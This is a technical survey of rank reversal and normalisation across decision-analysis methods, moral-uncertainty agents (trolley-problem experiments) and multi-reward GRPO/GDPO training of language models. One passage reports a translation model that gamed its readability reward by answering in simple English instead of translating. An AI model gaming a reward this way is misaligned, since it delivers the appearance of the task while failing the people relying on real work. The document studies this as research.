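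Whether ranks reverse depends largely on how close the totals are. Suppliers 3 and 5, the neighbouring pair with the closest totals (0.586 and 0.576), changed places in three of the four trials that produced any reversal. Wang and Triantaphyllou likewise observed that irregularities tend to occur when options are close. The scoring rule also matters, since a plain weighted sum of the same normalised scores keeps all eight suppliers in order when the ninth is added.

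### What a failure means

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a method fails such tests. Hamel and Kostner (2024) write in *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* that some type of reversal occurs in virtually every method, and that the implications are "still highly debated". The argument resembles the one over copied options in AHP, but concerns ranking methods in general.

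Wang and Triantaphyllou treat failing a test as a defect in the method. They see "no legitimate reason" for the best option to change when an option that was already losing gets worse. An analyst who agrees should switch to a method that passes. The multiplicative version of AHP passes all three tests, but they note that it uses less information than ELECTRE. They raise the idea of a new method that combines qualities of both. In the real cases, the multiplicative version usually chose the same best option as ELECTRE but often ranked the others quite differently. It also cannot handle scores of zero, which ruled out two of the ten cases.

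For TOPSIS, the equivalent repair is to set the ends of each scale in advance and use them both for normalising and as the best and worst points. This removes the dependence entirely. Costa and colleagues note that a later option may fall outside the fixed ends, in which case the analyst must reject it or move the ends. They also note that fixed ends can be too wide to be useful, as when a grading scale runs from 0 to 100 but all the grades lie between 15 and 40. In their own variant, the decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable level and a desired level on each criterion. The method removes options below the minimum and gives no credit above the desired level.

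Roy and his colleagues interpret the same failures as a sign that the data do not settle the order. Figueira and Roy (2009), in *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives..."*, replied to Wang and Triantaphyllou that ELECTRE's results need to be interpreted under a different philosophy. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *ELECTRE Methods*, explain that decision analysis does not uncover a pre-existing true ranking, so a method cannot be wrong for missing it. When two options change places, the analyst learns that the comparison between them was not robust. They do not treat cycles as a defect either, since majorities of criteria can form them just as majorities of voters can.

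On this view, the analyst keeps the method but should report that the data do not determine the order of A and B if they change places when the option set or the thresholds change. Figueira and colleagues add that a stable ranking is not necessarily a sound one. A weighted sum may give the same order every time while treating rough grades as exact measurements.

That last point is right, and it limits how much an analyst can learn from reversals. With fixed ends, adding another option will never reverse the order of A and B, however poor the data are, so the absence of a reversal is no evidence that their order is secure. Reversals can also occur when the data are precise. Even if the speeds and safety scores of the delivery routes were exact, adding D would still reverse the order of A and B under TOPSIS. The routes lack an agreed exchange rate between speed and safety, and better measurements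 would not supply one.

Cabral and colleagues take a third position, which is to measure stability whatever one thinks it means. Before publishing a ranking, an analyst would run the tests on the data at hand, report which options moved, and consider the results when choosing a method. Hamel and Kostner go further and use reversals as information. Their method counts how many options a given option matches or beats under the weights least favourable to it, so an option can rise just because the set contains many weaker versions of it. They suggest removing every option the winner dominates and ranking again. If a quite different option then comes first, the decision-maker learns that there was a choice between a common type of option and a rare one.

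Measurement is the easiest of the three positions to act on because it does not require settling the philosophical dispute. But its value depends on testing changes that could really happen. A purchasing office worried about decoy bids should add bids at the most extreme prices its rules allow and check whether the winner changes. It would learn little from slightly worsening the bids it has received.

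## A learning agent with two moral theories and an option neither would choose

Designers of an AI system can also use the weighted sum when they are unsure which moral theory is right. Under utilitarianism, an action's merit depends on how much well-being it produces, while under deontological theories it depends on rules, such as a rule against causing harm. Suppose the designers have a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory. They can treat the theories as objectives and the credences as weights. Each option has a score under each theory, which philosophers call its choice-worthiness, and the agent picks the option with the highest weighted total.

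The two theories score actions in different units. A utilitarian score might count the people an action harms, while a deontological score reflects how badly the action breaks a rule. Multiplying every deontological score by ten changes none of that theory's preferences, but *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) found that this scaling changed the choices of an agent that added up the raw scores. A public buyer can decide what a quality point is worth in money, but it is much less clear who could decide how many harmed people equal one broken rule, because the theories disagree about that.

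### Giving each theory an equal say

The choice of exchange rate between two moral theories can determine which one prevails. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) illustrates this with total utilitarianism, which values the sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which values the average per person. If the two scales agree for a world with one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real choice, because the real world has billions of people, whereas average utilitarianism determines almost every real choice if the scales agree for a world with 10^100 people.

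They propose that theories with equal credence should have equal influence, and look for a normalisation that achieves this. They reject range normalisation, which Ted Lockhart suggested in 2000, using a case in which Sophie can save her family from a murderer only by lying. She has 1 per cent credence in a theory that forbids all lies and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad as moving from the top of the utilitarian scale to the bottom. If her family has four members, saving them covers only about 4/20,000,000,000 of that scale. Even after weighting by her credences, the case against lying is about fifty million times as strong as the case for it.

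A theory that sorts nearly all actions into "permitted" and "forbidden" has this advantage because most options lie at the ends of its range. The standard deviation depends on where all the options lie, so using it reduces the advantage. How much that would help Sophie depends on how widely the utilitarian scores vary.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give two formal arguments for standard-deviation normalisation, which they call variance normalisation. The first starts from a theory that scores all options equally and so has no influence. They measure any other theory's influence by the distance from its scores to the nearest set of equal scores. If this is the ordinary straight-line distance, influence is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories with equal influence must have equal standard deviations. If distance is instead the largest difference on any single option, the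 same argument gives range normalisation.

The second argument borrows the idea of voting power. A theory's voting power is how much a tiny increase in credence in it would improve the agent's decisions by that theory's own standards, before anyone knows how the rest of the credence is divided. Under the paper's assumptions, only standard-deviation normalisation makes this improvement the same for every theory. If voting power instead counts only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much better the new decision is, the argument supports a different rule, which equalises the average absolute difference between pairs of options. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer standard-deviation normalisation mainly because it is the only rule that both arguments can support.

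They also distinguish "narrow" normalisation, which uses only the options in the current decision, from "broad" normalisation, which uses all the decisions the agent might face, and they favour the broad kind. With two options, any narrow rule reduces to a credence-weighted majority vote, as range normalisation did with the delivery routes, and can produce cycles. A narrow rule also gives every theory the same spread in every decision, even if one theory regards the decision as trivial. Broad normalisation avoids both problems, but they accept that people often couldn't apply it, because it requires knowing how an option compares with all possible ones.

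Armstrong (2018), who worked on the problem with the same three philosophers, asks what these rules measure in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. He scores whole policies (complete plans of behaviour), so the range is the gap between the best and the worst policy. It is unclear why the worst policy should matter, and using it might invite extortion. Armstrong prefers the gap between the mean and the maximum, which shows how much better the best policy is than a random one. On this view, an agent's purpose is to make that improvement.

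Yet range normalisation has better formal properties, although none of the rules satisfies IIA. Adding an exact copy of a policy can change the mean and the standard deviation, but never the range. The mean-to-maximum rule also treats mirror-image theories differently. A theory that scores four options 0, 10, 10 and 10 has a gap of 2.5 between mean and maximum, while one that scores them 10, 0, 0 and 0 has a gap of 7.5. Dividing each theory's scores by its gap gives the first theory three times the influence of the second.

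### The trolley experiment

In 2021 Ecoffet and Lehman tested standard-deviation normalisation in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn high scores. Their agent moves around a small grid based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for X people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto another track and hits one bystander instead. In one version the agent can also trigger a "doomsday" event that harms many people.

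| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, while the deontological score for doing nothing is 0 because the agent did not cause the harm.

For each theory, a neural network learns to predict the total future score of each possible move. The algorithm normalises these predictions by standard deviation, weights each theory by its credence and takes the move with the highest total.

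The predictions must take into account that the agent will keep compromising between the theories. Ecoffet and Lehman show why with a version of the trolley problem in which the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the track, but must first lie to a guard. When each network predicted outcomes as if its own theory would control the next move, the agent often told the lie and then did not push the man, which is worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one. Their algorithm, Variance-SARSA, avoids this by learning from the moves the agent actually makes.

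Ecoffet and Lehman trained the agent for 10 million steps with different credences and with X between 1 and 10, then mapped its choices. Neither theory favours doomsday, but when it was available, the agent did nothing in many situations where it would otherwise have switched. The maps come from one training run per variant, and the paper does not report what share of the choices changed.

### How doomsday changes the exchange rate

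The effect is easy to reproduce for a single decision with X = 10. Switching then scores 9 higher than doing nothing under the utilitarian theory and 1 lower under the deontological one.

| | Without doomsday | With doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian standard deviation | 4.5 | 138.9 |
| Deontological standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Normalised utilitarian case for switching | 9/4.5 = 2.00 | 9/138.9 = 0.065 |
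| Normalised deontological case for doing nothing | 1/0.5 = 2.00 | 1/4.5 = 0.222 |
| Utilitarian credence needed to switch | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As with the delivery routes, the threshold is one case divided by the sum of both. Here the numerator is the deontological case. Adding the doomsday option multiplies the utilitarian standard deviation by 31 and the deontological one by 9, so the effective weight of utilitarianism falls much further. At equal credences, one deontological point counts as much as 9 harmed people without the doomsday option and about 31 with it.

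Adding doomsday favours inaction here only because of the particular scores. If its deontological score were −100 instead of −10, adding it would lower the threshold to 0.25 and favour switching. Other normalisations do not help much. Range normalisation also moves the threshold from 0.50 to 0.77, and the mean-to-maximum rule moves it to 0.76. The Borda count leaves it at 0.50, but would give the same answer if the trolley threatened a million people.

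In the experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over the states that the agent encounters and use the square root of that average for every decision, rather than calculating a new standard deviation each time. This is closer to broad normalisation, and it lets a theory count for more when it has more at stake. The next table shows the effect in a simplified case, where the agent faces only the one decision and X is spread evenly between 1 and 10. The entries are the utilitarian credence needed to switch.

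| People on the track | Single decision, without doomsday | Single decision, with doomsday | Averaged variance, without doomsday | Averaged variance, with doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Averaging makes the threshold depend on the number of people even without doomsday, as it should. Doomsday still affects the threshold, because it is available in every decision and inflates the average too. With ten people on the track, the threshold rises even more than in the single decision. The thresholds in the real grid may differ, because the agent moves square by square and the average covers every state on its way.

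Averaging over visited states also makes the exchange rate depend on the agent's own behaviour. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which the algorithm switches between two actions forever. When the agent takes the first action, the states it visits produce standard deviations that favour the second, and when it takes the second, they favour the first. This switching did not happen in the trolley experiments.

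### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative, Nash voting, doesn't use normalisation. They train a separate sub-agent to maximise each theory's score. All the sub-agents start with the same voting budget, and at each step they use some of it to vote for or against the possible moves. The algorithm multiplies each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory and picks the move with the highest total. The aim of training is a Nash equilibrium, in which no sub-agent could do better by changing only its own votes.

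The credence multiplies the votes and not the budget, which matters because designers could otherwise change the winner by splitting a theory in two. Suppose the credence set the budget, and casting v votes cost v². With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, utilitarianism could cast √0.6 = 0.77 votes and deontology √0.4 = 0.63. If the designers then split deontology into two versions with the same preferences and a credence of 0.2 each, the two could together cast 2√0.2 = 0.89 votes and would win. This resembles the effect of copying an option in AHP, except that here an objective is copied.

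Adding doomsday did not change the choices under Nash voting. Standard-deviation normalisation forces each theory to use part of its influence against doomsday, and utilitarianism uses more of its influence this way. A sub-agent in Nash voting can instead save its votes for options that have a chance of winning. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting satisfies IIA in general, but have no proof.

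This freedom to vote tactically causes another problem. In the basic trolley problem, both sub-agents spend their whole budget on their preferred option, so the theory with more credence wins whether two people are on the track or ten. But when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with one budget, the sub-agents did save votes if the first involved few people.

Nash voting also rejects compromises. In another version, the agent can push the large man (−1, −4), divert the trolley into two people (−2, −1) or do nothing (−X, 0), where the first number is the utilitarian score. When X is large, diverting the trolley is nearly the best option by both scores, but Nash voting almost never chose it. Standard-deviation normalisation readily chose it. In a single decision with X = 10, standard-deviation normalisation diverts the trolley at any utilitarian credence between 0.23 and 0.88.

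Training was also often unstable. For the unstable runs, Ecoffet and Lehman published the map they judged closest to the equilibrium. This makes the evidence for Nash voting weaker than the evidence for the doomsday effect, which follows from the arithmetic.

Another way to avoid normalisation is to pick a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and follow it. But if a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent favours something like doomsday, and the agent draws again at every step, it has a 63 per cent chance of triggering the disaster within 1,000 steps.

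### Why deleting dominated options is not enough

Doomsday is a dominated option, so the simplest fix is to delete it before calculating the standard deviations. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) suggest a fix of this kind, measuring the spread only among undominated options. Their example is a grant-maker who is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient animals do.

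| Proposal | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and standard-deviation normalisation, disease eradication wins the grant if nobody submits the rat proposal. Including that proposal raises the all-species theory's standard deviation from 4.1 to 28.4 and barely changes the other theory's, so cash transfers win. If the standard deviations are measured without the rat proposal, disease eradication wins again.

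Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this repair fails if any theory with even a little credence favours the bad option. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.001 in a third theory that approves of doomsday and is indifferent between switching and doing nothing. Doomsday is then no longer dominated, so it has to stay in the calculation. The third theory has far too little weight to bring doomsday about, but a designer who raises its credence from 0 to 0.001 moves the threshold for switching from 0.50 to 0.77.

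The repair also does not cover options that score well under one theory but have no chance of being chosen. Pushing the large man is one, because it has the best utilitarian score. In a single decision with X = 10 and a utilitarian credence of 0.4, the agent diverts the trolley into two people. If pushing the man becomes impossible, the agent does nothing, even though it would not have pushed him.

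Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also examine Nash bargaining, which is different from Nash voting. It measures each theory's gain over a "disagreement point", raises that gain to the power of the theory's credence, and picks the option that maximises the product. Whether doomsday affects the agent's choice depends on how the disagreement point is set. Suppose X = 10 in the trolley case, the theories have equal credence, and the agent can randomise. If the disagreement point consists of each theory's worst score among undominated options, the agent tosses a fair coin between switching and doing nothing, with or without doomsday. If it consists of each theory's worst score among all options, adding doomsday makes the agent do nothing for certain.

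Bargaining can also give different answers depending on whether the same decisions are made together or separately. If one decision matters a lot under the first theory and another matters a lot under the second, bargaining over both together settles each in favor of the theory under which it matters more. Bargaining over them one at a time leads to a coin toss each time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum.

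Armstrong (2019), in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, proposes a repair that handles the third theory better. It replaces the random policy in the mean-to-maximum rule with a "random dictator", which picks a theory with probability equal to its credence and follows that theory's favourite policy. Adding an option that no theory favours, or a copy of an existing option, cannot change this baseline. In the trolley problem, the threshold is 0.50 with or without the doomsday option. Adding the third theory at a credence of 0.001 raises the threshold only to about 0.51.

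The drawback is that credence counts twice. A theory with a high credence is often the dictator, so the gap between its best policy and the baseline is small, and dividing by that gap increases its influence. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in the trolley problem, utilitarianism has 2.25 times the influence of deontology instead of 1.5 times. Armstrong considered some corrections but found that, with them, slight changes in the scores could make the result jump.

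### Later work

*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) shows that normalising each decision separately can lead to a plan that is worse than another available plan according to every theory. An agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to learn something that will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. If that is the first theory, the agent will choose between an option scoring (5, 1) and one scoring (4, 4). If it is the second, the choice will be between (1, 5) and (4, 4). With only two options, both range and standard-deviation normalisation favour the option ranked higher by the theory with more credence, so the agent gives up (4, 4) in either case. By each theory, this plan has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing (4, 4) would score 4.

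Averaging the variance over both decisions, as in the trolley experiment, solves this case. The two theories then have the same standard deviation, so a gain of 1 with credence 0.6 no longer outweighs a loss of 3 with credence 0.4. But the agent's choice now depends partly on a decision it did not face. Gustafsson objects to similar solutions because he thinks unavailable options should not matter. If we instead normalise over all possible options, the variance may be undefined for a theory with no upper or lower limit on its scores. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors avoid this by weighting options by the agent's original probabilities, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that the right choice now should depend on what the agent believed at the start.

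Some later systems rank the theories instead of weighing them. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a higher-ranked theory takes priority over a lower-ranked one, so the system needs no exchange rate between them that the doomsday option could alter. It still needs another way to handle theories of equal rank. A fixed ranking may also be too rigid. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) raises this objection to an earlier system, arguing that a child's welfare may matter more than a promise in one situation and less in another.

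Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let the credences change with the situation. They argue that an agent with little time or computing power should trust utilitarian predictions less. The credences may also depend on which options are available. Suppose a self-driving car can save three pedestrians only by swerving, which will probably kill its passenger. If the car could instead scrape along a wall, at some risk to the passenger and one pedestrian, they think its credence in the utilitarian case for the swerve should fall.

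In this model, the agent's credence in each theory can differ between options in the same decision, so the agent can choose an option that every theory ranks lower. A firefighting robot must choose between a room with scarce insulin and a room with a patient. The first theory scores the insulin room 1 and the patient's room 0, and the second scores them 4 and 3, so both favour the insulin. For the insulin room, the robot's credence is 0.6 in the first theory and 0.4 in the second. For the patient's room, the credences are 0.13 and 0.87, because there the second theory relies on a simple rule and needs no difficult prediction. The credence-weighted totals are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 for the insulin and about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 for the patient, so the robot goes to the patient.

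Standard-deviation normalisation never overrides a unanimous preference in this way. Szabo and Modgil compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not regard it as a defect. But the result depends on the zero point of each theory's scale. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores changes none of its preferences, yet the insulin room then wins by 1 to 0. Such a constant cancels out only if the credences are the same for every option, so a designer who lets them differ would have to justify the zero point of each scale as well as its unit.

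## Language models trained on several rewards within a group of answers

The trolley agent normalised each theory's scores over the situations it met in training. Developers of language models now use much the same arithmetic, but their option set is a handful of answers the model has just written for one prompt. They score each answer on several objectives, such as correctness, format and brevity. Each score is a reward, and a simple program computes it in most of the experiments below.

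### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024, and developers have since adopted it widely. With a single reward it works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often between 4 and 16.
2. The reward function scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
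4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO avoids training this second model by comparing each answer with the others in its group. An answer's advantage is therefore always relative to its group, so training encourages a mediocre answer if the rest of the group is weak but discourages the same answer if the rest is strong.

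With one reward, the group cannot change the order of two answers, because the same mean is subtracted from both rewards and both are divided by the same positive number. The group can still change the sign of an answer's advantage, and this alone harms training. In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) sampled 128 answers to each of 250 prompts and used the sign of each answer's advantage among all 128 as the reference. In random groups of two or four, an answer's advantage often had the opposite sign, and this happened less often in groups of eight. When Kim deliberately reversed 5 per cent of the signs while training a small model on school mathematics, accuracy fell by about 4 per cent.

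### Summing first or normalising first

A developer training a model on several rewards must either compute each answer's weighted total and then normalise the totals, or normalise each reward separately and then add each answer's resulting advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) proposed the second method under the name Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization.

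Write w_k for the stated weight of reward k, σ_k for its standard deviation in the group, and d_k for the amount by which answer A beats answer B on it. The means cancel when one advantage is subtracted from the other, which leaves

- summing first: A's lead = (sum of w_k · d_k) / (standard deviation of the totals);
- normalising first: A's lead = sum of (w_k / σ_k) · d_k.

In the first formula, the group affects A's lead only through a common divisor, so it can change the size of the lead but not reverse it. In the second, each reward has its own divisor, which makes the effective weight of reward k equal to w_k/σ_k. Adding another answer to the group can therefore change the rewards' relative weights.

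Suppose four answers have the same scores as the four delivery routes, with correctness in place of speed and brevity in place of safety, and the weights are equal. The table gives the answers' advantages.

| Answer | Correctness, brevity | Summing first, without D | Summing first, with D | Normalising first, without D | Normalising first, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 60 | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.88 |
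| B | 60, 80 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 1.43 | 1.71 |
| C | 10, 40 | −1.41 | −0.59 | −2.54 | −1.05 |
| D | 5, 0 | | −1.33 | | −2.54 |

When the algorithm normalises the rewards before combining them, B leads A by 0.32. If the model also writes D, A leads B by 0.17. D is the worst answer on both counts and training will discourage it strongly, but its presence changes which of the two good answers training reinforces more. As with the routes, D changes the exchange rate between the objectives. It cuts the value of a point of brevity from 2.0 points of correctness to 1.2, while B gives up 1.5 points of correctness for each point of brevity it gains over A. This reversal follows from GDPO's formulas, but nobody has reported it from a training run.

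After adding up the normalised rewards, GDPO also subtracts the mean of all the advantages in the training batch, which covers hundreds of prompts, and divides by their standard deviation. Every answer in the batch gets the same shift and division, so A and B keep their order. Their advantages also keep their signs, because the advantages in each group already average zero.

Summing the rewards first keeps the order of two answers from depending on the rest of the group, but the units of the rewards determine how they trade off, as in any sum of raw scores. The group still affects whether training encourages or discourages an answer, and how strongly. If two answers scoring 100 on both rewards replaced C and D, the mean total would rise to 172.5. A and B would then both have negative advantages, with A still ahead.

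### The reasons for normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues consider a group of two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. Summing the rewards before normalizing gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the answers' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, although the better answer meets one objective in the first case and both in the second. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case, twice what it gives in the first.

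A simpler repair would be to sum the rewards first and not divide by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was learning to call software tools. The model's correctness reward rose about as high as under GDPO, but it never learned the required format, and none of its test answers followed that format.

The second part of their argument, about answers with equal totals, rests on an example that does not work. Three answers score (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so every total is 1 and summing the rewards before normalising gives three advantages of zero. They expect GDPO to tell these answers apart, but it also gives three zeros, because the second reward is always 1 minus the first and the two cancel once normalised.

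The general claim is still right, and *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, includes a proof that answers with equal totals can get different advantages when each reward is normalised separately. Suppose four answers score (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The first three have the same total, but GDPO gives the first an advantage of 0.73 and the next two 0.42, because fewer answers in the group earned the first reward. If the third answer had scored (1, 0) instead, the first would get 0.42 and the second 0.73. So, at least between answers with equal totals, the finer distinctions that GDPO's supporters count in its favour come from the other answers in the group.

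Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) reached the same formula in *MO-GRPO*, starting from a different problem. They show that when the rewards are summed first, the advantage follows whichever reward varies most. They trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. On a sample sentence, one model trained with GRPO raised its readability score to 0.99 by answering in simple English instead of translating. A separate language model then compared translations from the trained versions of that model with those from the untrained version. It preferred the GRPO translations 36 per cent of the time and the MO-GRPO translations 69 per cent of the time.

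Ichihara and colleagues also prove that their method preserves the order of answers when a reward is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. This is a useful property, and range normalisation has it too, but it protects the order only against a change of units, not against a change in the group of answers.

In *Multi-GRPO*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025) normalise each reward separately when training text-to-image models. The rewards cover the accuracy and colour of any lettering, and visual quality. Like Ichihara and colleagues, they argue that rewards with large scales or variances would otherwise dominate a weighted sum.

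Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In the table, the second objective for tool use is following the format, and for mathematics it is staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). All figures are percentages.

| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Second objective, GRPO | Second objective, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
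| Tool use, Qwen2.5 3B | 39.2 | 40.9 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.1 | 29.4 | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.2 | 53.1 | 97.9 | 99.8 |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3 4B | 54.6 | 56.9 | 97.5 | 99.9 |

The tool-use figures are averages over five runs. GDPO compares most favorably with GRPO on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students. On four easier mathematics tests, the two larger models were sometimes slightly more accurate after GRPO, though GDPO always kept more answers within the length limit. With two rewards, GDPO raised the pass rate on all four programming test sets by 1 to 3 percentage points. With three rewards, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and exceeded the length limit less often.

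### A reward that hardly varies gains weight

Since the effective weight is w_k/σ_k, a reward counts for more when the answers in a group hardly differ on it. Suppose two of four answers score 0.70 on a length reward and the other two score 0.71, and that two of the four are correct. Both rewards then have a normalised gap of 2, so if their w_k are equal, a difference of 0.01 on length counts as much as getting the answer right. The effective weight grows as the differences shrink, up to a cap set by a small constant in the divisor, but a reward has no effect when all the answers score the same on it.

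Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, think something like this happened in their experiments. Their length reward lay between 0.61 and about 0.76 for every answer that earned it. When all four answers in a group earned it, the format reward was constant and dropped out, and GDPO scaled often trivial differences in length up to full size. They suggest this as one of three possible reasons why GDPO reached a lower training reward than their own method, but have not separated the effects of the three.

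Normalisation amplifies random variation as much as real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, in ordinary GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation makes the update noisier on prompts where the reward varies little, other things being equal. The minimum noise is inversely proportional to the variance. Some prompts therefore contribute more noise than others even with a single reward. When several rewards are normalised, the noise from one can also outweigh the signal from another on the same prompt.

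Rewards that can only be 0 or 1 limit the effect in small groups. Olaleye and colleagues point out that in a group of four, such a reward has a standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58 unless it is constant, so the effective weights differ by at most 15 per cent. In a group of 16 they can differ by a factor of two. For example, suppose eight of the 16 answers are correct, 15 are within the length limit, and the one long answer is correct. Summing the rewards before normalising gives the long correct answer and a short wrong answer the same advantage, −0.88. Normalising each reward before summing gives the short wrong answer −0.74 and the long correct one −2.87. Training then discourages the long correct answer almost four times as strongly as the short wrong one, because running over the limit has become rare.

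A model usually masters the easy rewards early, so training tends to reach a point where scores on those rewards are near their maximum. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, give an example with four answers scored on correctness and format. GRPO gives two of the answers identical advantages. GDPO gives the larger advantage to the less correct of the two because its format is better, even though the format scores are already near their maximum.

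Their correction multiplies the weight of each reward by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the position of the reward's batch average between a preset minimum (0) and a preset maximum (1), and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that format adds 2 to an answer's advantage and correctness subtracts 1, and that s is 0.9 for format and 0.5 for correctness. Without the correction, the answer has an advantage of 1. With γ = 1, it has 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.3, so training now discourages it. The sign changes at γ = ln 2 / ln 5, or about 0.43. In mathematics, the correction improved accuracy over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on one training run per method. The advantage still depends on the group, because σ_k stays in the formula.

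### Conflicting results

Later experiments have not confirmed that normalising first is generally better. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length. Summing first gave average accuracies of 39.0 and 46.3 per cent. GDPO gave 13.4 and 14.7 per cent, below the untrained models, but kept at least 97.8 per cent of answers within the length limit.

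The growing weight of the length reward is not enough to explain the collapse. Jiang and colleagues also tested separate normalisation without GDPO's batch-wide step, and it reached 38.8 and 45.4 per cent. The two versions order the answers in every group identically, so the order cannot explain why only one of them collapsed. On tool use, though, the larger model did better with GDPO (60.1 per cent) than with the version without the batch-wide step (44.3 per cent). Liu and colleagues also found that training occasionally failed when they removed that step. Some of these differences probably reflect unstable training more than the merits of either formula.

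In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained models to modify drug-like molecules so that some properties improved and others did not get worse. The starting model succeeded in 33.7 per cent of cases. Success fell to 24.2 per cent after training on a plain average of the properties, and to 9.5 per cent when each property was instead normalised before adding. Gao and colleagues then replaced both sums with rules that put most weight on an answer's worst property, and converted each property to a score between 0 and 1 using thresholds set in advance. With these two changes, the order of combining and normalising made little difference: success was 48.9 per cent when the properties were combined first and 47.0 per cent when they were normalised first.

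Olaleye and colleagues found mixed results when they compared GRPO and GDPO on new prompts. With two rewards, GRPO scored 0.479 for accuracy and GDPO scored 0.474. With three rewards, GDPO was ahead by 0.446 to 0.397. With four rewards, GRPO was marginally ahead in the two runs they recorded.

### Whether reversals average out over many groups

A reversal in one group has little effect on training, because training uses many thousands of groups. If D appears in some groups and not others, its effects might cancel out.

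Part of the effect cancels when averaged over groups. If the model writes A, B, C and D a quarter of the time each, a group of four that contains A and B has 16 equally likely ways to fill its other two places. Under separate normalisation, A leads in seven of these, B leads in five and they tie in four. A's average lead is only 0.005.

But larger groups do not restore the exchange rate that the stated weights imply. As the group grows, its standard deviations approach those of the model's answers overall, and A's lead approaches 0.17. If training then stops the model from writing D, so that it writes A, B and C equally often, B leads instead, by a margin that approaches 0.32. Chance in sampling no longer matters in either case, but the exchange rate now depends on how often the model writes each answer, which training changes.

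Olaleye and colleagues prove a general version. If the standard deviations are treated as constants, GDPO's average update optimizes a weighted sum in which reward k has weight w_k/σ_k(x) on prompt x. Averaging over groups removes the noise around these weights, but the weights still vary from prompt to prompt, so a developer who states one exchange rate between correctness and brevity in effect trains on thousands of different ones. Summing the rewards without dividing would keep the stated rate on every prompt. GRPO divides after summing, which changes how much each prompt counts but not the rate between rewards within it.

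Nobody seems to have published a count of how often another answer in the group reverses the order of two answers in real training. The nearest measurement is by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who studied training for tool use in *GPDPO*. They call an answer conflicted if it scores above the group's mean on one reward and below it on another. They kept certain answers fixed, replaced the rest of the group and checked whether the fixed answers' labels changed.

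| | Two rewards | Three rewards |
|---|---|---|
| New companions, groups of 4 | 9.2% | 15.9% |
| New companions, groups of 64 | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Group enlarged from 4 to 64 | 16.2% | 27.1% |

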